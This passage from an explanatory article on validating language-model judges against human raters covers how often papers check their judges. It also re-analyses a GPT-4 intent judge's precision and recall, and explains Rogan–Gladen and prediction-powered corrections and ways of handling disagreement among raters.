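Errors in opposite directions cancel in the signed difference, so it isn't enough on its own either. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that TextBlob, an older sentiment program based on word lists and rules, had an average bias of only 0.02 points, compared with 0.07 for the judge models, but made larger errors on individual sentences. They therefore report bias, average error and alpha separately.

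### How often researchers check their judges

*Order in the Evaluation Court* (2026), a survey of papers from four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025, found 679 text-generation papers that used a judge model, of which 254 (37%) explicitly compared it with human judgements. Citing this survey, Vaugrante and Hagendorff also write that fewer than 8% of text-generation studies that use a judge validate it against people. That figure is 254 as a share of all 3,334 text-generation papers in the survey, most of which did not use a judge.

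So the practice is much more common than the misquoted figure suggests, though most papers still skip it. Some of them could have done it cheaply. Another 179 papers used both a judge and human raters without reporting a comparison, and about three-quarters of those had both score at least one of the same criteria. (Language models extracted these facts from the papers. On a sample of 110, they agreed with human readers 95% of the time about whether a paper used a judge and 90% about whether it used human raters.)

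Where papers did make the comparison, the results depended on what the judge was scoring. In 70 papers that people read closely, judges had fairly high median correlations with human raters on overall quality, but about 0.4 or less on fluency and coherence. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), a study of 20 evaluation tasks, also found large differences between tasks and recommends validating a judge on human annotations for the particular task. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that researchers may have adopted judges before testing them properly. The judge in Krites, Apple's design for reusing stored answers, had 99 agreements out of 100, but this is weak evidence of how the same model would score students' questions.

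### Guessing what a customer wants

In *Forecasting Live Chat Intent from Browsing History*, Yoon, Bin Rabiah and colleagues (2024) checked their judge and reported enough to show how much the result of such a check depends on the choice of pairs. They wanted to predict why a customer of an American home-improvement retailer was about to open a live chat. GPT-3.5 read the customer's browsing history and wrote five questions the customer might ask. GPT-4, now long outdated, then judged whether each question had the same intent as the customer's own messages.

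Yoon and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge because older similarity measures could miss a wrong product name, or the difference between asking for an installation manual and asking for installation services. Human workers checked 200 of GPT-4's verdicts. Kappa was 0.71, precision was 91.8% and recall was 82.6%. The researchers conclude that GPT-4 was reliable and slightly less generous than people.

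According to GPT-4, the system's first guess matched the customer's intent for a share of 0.2567 of customers. Multiplying by precision removes the false matches, and dividing by recall adds the missed ones:

0.2567 × 0.918 / 0.826 ≈ 0.285

This is valid only if the checked pairs had the same mix of matches and non-matches as the first guesses. Precision depends on that mix, because a judge that sees more non-matches has more chances to accept one wrongly. Yoon and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 200 pairs, but if their three figures all come from the same verdicts, the counts must have been roughly these:

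| | People: same intent | People: different intent |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4: same intent** | 96 | 9 |
| **GPT-4: different intent** | 20 | 75 |

GPT-4 accepted about 105 of these 200 pairs. If they had been a random sample of first guesses, it would have accepted about 51. The condition therefore almost certainly fails, and 0.285 isn't a safe estimate.

The formula is even less suited to the best-of-five rate of 0.45, where a customer counts as a success if GPT-4 accepts any of five guesses. Each extra guess is another chance for a false match. If a judge wrongly accepts 10% of unrelated guesses, independently of one another, it will find a match for 41% of the customers who have no correct guess (1 − 0.9⁵). A missed match, however, doesn't change a customer's result if the judge accepts another guess. Precision and recall for single pairs don't capture either effect. To correct the rate,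 the researchers would have needed people to read all five guesses for a sample of customers and decide whether any matched.

The published examples raise another doubt, about the standard people used. One customer who had lost a receipt wanted to know whether they could still return a thermostat. GPT-4 and the human checker both accepted a guess about restocking fees as having the same intent. Another customer asked whether a particular recliner rocked and where to try it, and both accepted a request for more information about the lift recliners on the website. A full answer to either guess could leave the customer's question unanswered. Agreement with people shows only that the judge applies their standard, which here seems to have been looser than the definitions of intent based on goals or answers.

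### Correcting for both kinds of error

When the mix differs, a more suitable correction uses sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of non-matches that the judge rejects. Neither depends directly on how common matches are. If π is the true match rate, the rate q that the judge reports is:

q = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

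Solving for π gives a formula that epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

π = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the reconstructed counts, sensitivity is about 0.83 and specificity about 0.90, so the corrected first-guess rate is (0.2567 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.83 + 0.90 − 1), or about 0.21. This correction lowers the reported rate, which the simple formula had raised. Most first guesses were wrong, so GPT-4 had many more chances to record a false match than to miss a true one.

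This estimate assumes that the non-matches in the checked sample were about as hard to reject as those among the first guesses. It also assumes that the researchers didn't pick the pairs by GPT-4's verdict. The counts would fit such a selection, with about half the pairs accepted and half rejected. In that case, the correction should apply the share of each verdict that people called a match, which was 91.8% for accepted pairs and about 21% for rejected ones, to the first guesses. The corrected rate would then be 0.2567 × 0.918 + 0.7433 × 0.21, or about 0.39.

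The published figures are therefore compatible with a true rate of 21% or 39%, depending on how the researchers sampled the 200 pairs. The 21% figure may be too low. With five guesses, the weakest version of the system got a match for only 29% of customers, while independent false matches at a rate of 10% would alone produce 41%. GPT-4 must have made fewer false matches on the real guesses, or made several for the same customers. The researchers didn't report how they chose the pairs, and knowing this would reduce the uncertainty more than a larger sample could.

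A corrected rate also needs a wider confidence interval, because the error rates are themselves estimates. If the judge scored n pairs, and people's checks covered m₁ real matches and m₀ non-matches, the approximate variance of π is:

[ q(1 − q)/n + π² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ + (1 − π)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ ] / (sens + spec − 1)²

The published rates all correspond to whole numbers of customers out of 300, so n was probably 300. With m₁ = 116 and m₀ = 84, the 95% interval around the corrected rate of 0.21 runs from about 0.11 to 0.31. The interval around the uncorrected rate, 0.21 to 0.31, is half as wide, but it ignores the judge's errors. Even if GPT-4 scored an unlimited number of first guesses, the corrected interval would still extend about 7 percentage points either side. Most of that remaining uncertainty comes from specificity, so when matches are rare, raters' time is best used to check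 more non-matches.

The formula is unreliable for a poor judge. If sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the judge is hardly better than chance, and the formula divides by a number near zero, which magnifies every error. It gives a negative rate whenever the share of pairs the judge marks as matches is below its false-match rate.

The judge's errors matter less when comparing systems. If it makes errors at the same rates on both systems, correcting for them widens the difference between the systems but can't reverse it. So Yoon and colleagues' main result, that guesses improved when the system first predicted the customer's broad topic (0.2567 against 0.1333), probably holds. It would be less certain if one system wrote vaguer questions that GPT-4 was more likely to accept.

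### Combining many judge scores with a few human ones

Sensitivity and specificity apply to yes-or-no verdicts. For average scores, a method called prediction-powered inference is simpler and needs fewer assumptions. The judge scores every pair, people score a random sample of them, and the average gap in the sample corrects the overall average:

estimate = judge's average on all pairs + average of (human score − judge's score) on the checked pairs

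Suppose a judge's scores average 0.40 over 10,000 pairs. On 200 randomly chosen pairs, people score 0.05 higher on average, so the estimate is 0.45. If the gaps between person and judge have a standard deviation of 0.20, and the scores themselves have one of 0.30, the standard error is:

√(0.30² / 10,000 + 0.20² / 200) ≈ 0.0145

The 95% interval is 0.45 ± 0.03. Using the 200 human scores alone would give ± 0.04, so adding the judge narrows the interval as much as about 230 more human scores would. The second term removes any constant bias, whether the judge is too strict or too lenient, so the improvement depends on how closely the judge's scores follow people's from pair to pair. If the gaps between the two vary more than the human scores do, adding the judge makes the interval wider. Some versions of the method reduce the judge's weight to prevent this.

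The sample must be random, or the developer must weight it to match the whole set, as in the example with five score levels. The method corrects only averages, so a service can't use it to find which individual matches are false.

### When more than one score is reasonable

All these corrections treat the human score as the truth, but it isn't clear that the alien pair has a true score. Someone could defend a high score by arguing that both questions are really about encounters with extraterrestrials, or a low score by pointing out that a craft isn't an alien.

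Making raters choose a single score can hide which other scores they would accept. Suppose ten people would accept either 0.5 or 0.75 for a pair, but seven choose 0.5 when they have to pick one. A judge that gives 0.75 is then wrong by majority vote, although all ten would accept its score. If this happens on many pairs, a developer could reject a good judge in favour of one that is better only at matching the raters' tendency to pick the lower score.

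The developer can instead ask raters to mark every score they would accept, and count the judge as correct when most of them accept its score. Raters who accept nearly every score would make any judge look good, so the developer should also report the average number of scores marked and the result for a dummy judge that always gives 0.5. If the accepted scores for a pair fall on both sides of the cut-off, the raters haven't settled whether it is a match, and the developer should count that pair separately.

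The judge can also predict the spread of people's scores. The contest that Leonardelli and colleagues ran tested this with the Par data, measuring error as the average distance the predicted scores would have to move to match the real ones. For the alien pair, predicting that everyone would give 1 has an error of 3.25 points, while predicting that half would give −2 and half 4 has an error of 0.75. The best systems averaged between 1.0 and 1.2 points over 50 test pairs, compared with 3.2 for always predicting the most common pattern. However, these systems had access to many earlier scores from the same four people, and would have less information about new raters.

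A judge's scores won't necessarily show when people are divided. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested five models on questions with two defensible answers, such as moral dilemmas and ambiguous inferences. The models were fairly neutral when they answered the questions themselves. When they judged answers arguing for each side, they tended to favour one, even though the prompt for comparing the two answers allowed a tie. Those models are more than a year old, and the task wasn't matching questions. Still, a confident 1 from a judge is no evidence that people would agree on the pair, which is a reason to have people check some of the judge's most confident scores too.

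### Whether the judge could replace one of the raters

Mukherjee and colleagues compared judges with people by setting one person aside at a time and measuring whether the judge or that person agreed more closely with the rest. The same test suits question pairs because it doesn't require the judge to agree with people more than they agree with one another. But it can favor a judge that gives middling scores.

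On the alien pair, for example, one annotator gave 5 and the other three average 0. When the annotator who gave 5 is set aside, that person is 5 points from the average of the others, while a judge that gives 1 is only 1 point away. If any of the other three is set aside instead, the judge is again closer than that person to the average of the remaining annotators. The judge would therefore pass the test on this pair with a score that none of the four people gave.

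Counting how often two scores fall within one point of each other gives a different result. The annotators who gave 4 and 5 each have one such agreement, and the judge has none. A developer should report both measures and look separately at the question pairs where people's scores form distinct groups.

The test also needs enough pairs. If the judge comes closer than the person on 58 of 100 pairs, the 95% interval runs from 48% to 67%, so the two may be equally good. The test should also report a separate result for each rater. In a group like the Par annotators, where the average gap between two people can exceed 4 points, doing better than the most unusual rater is easy and shows very little.
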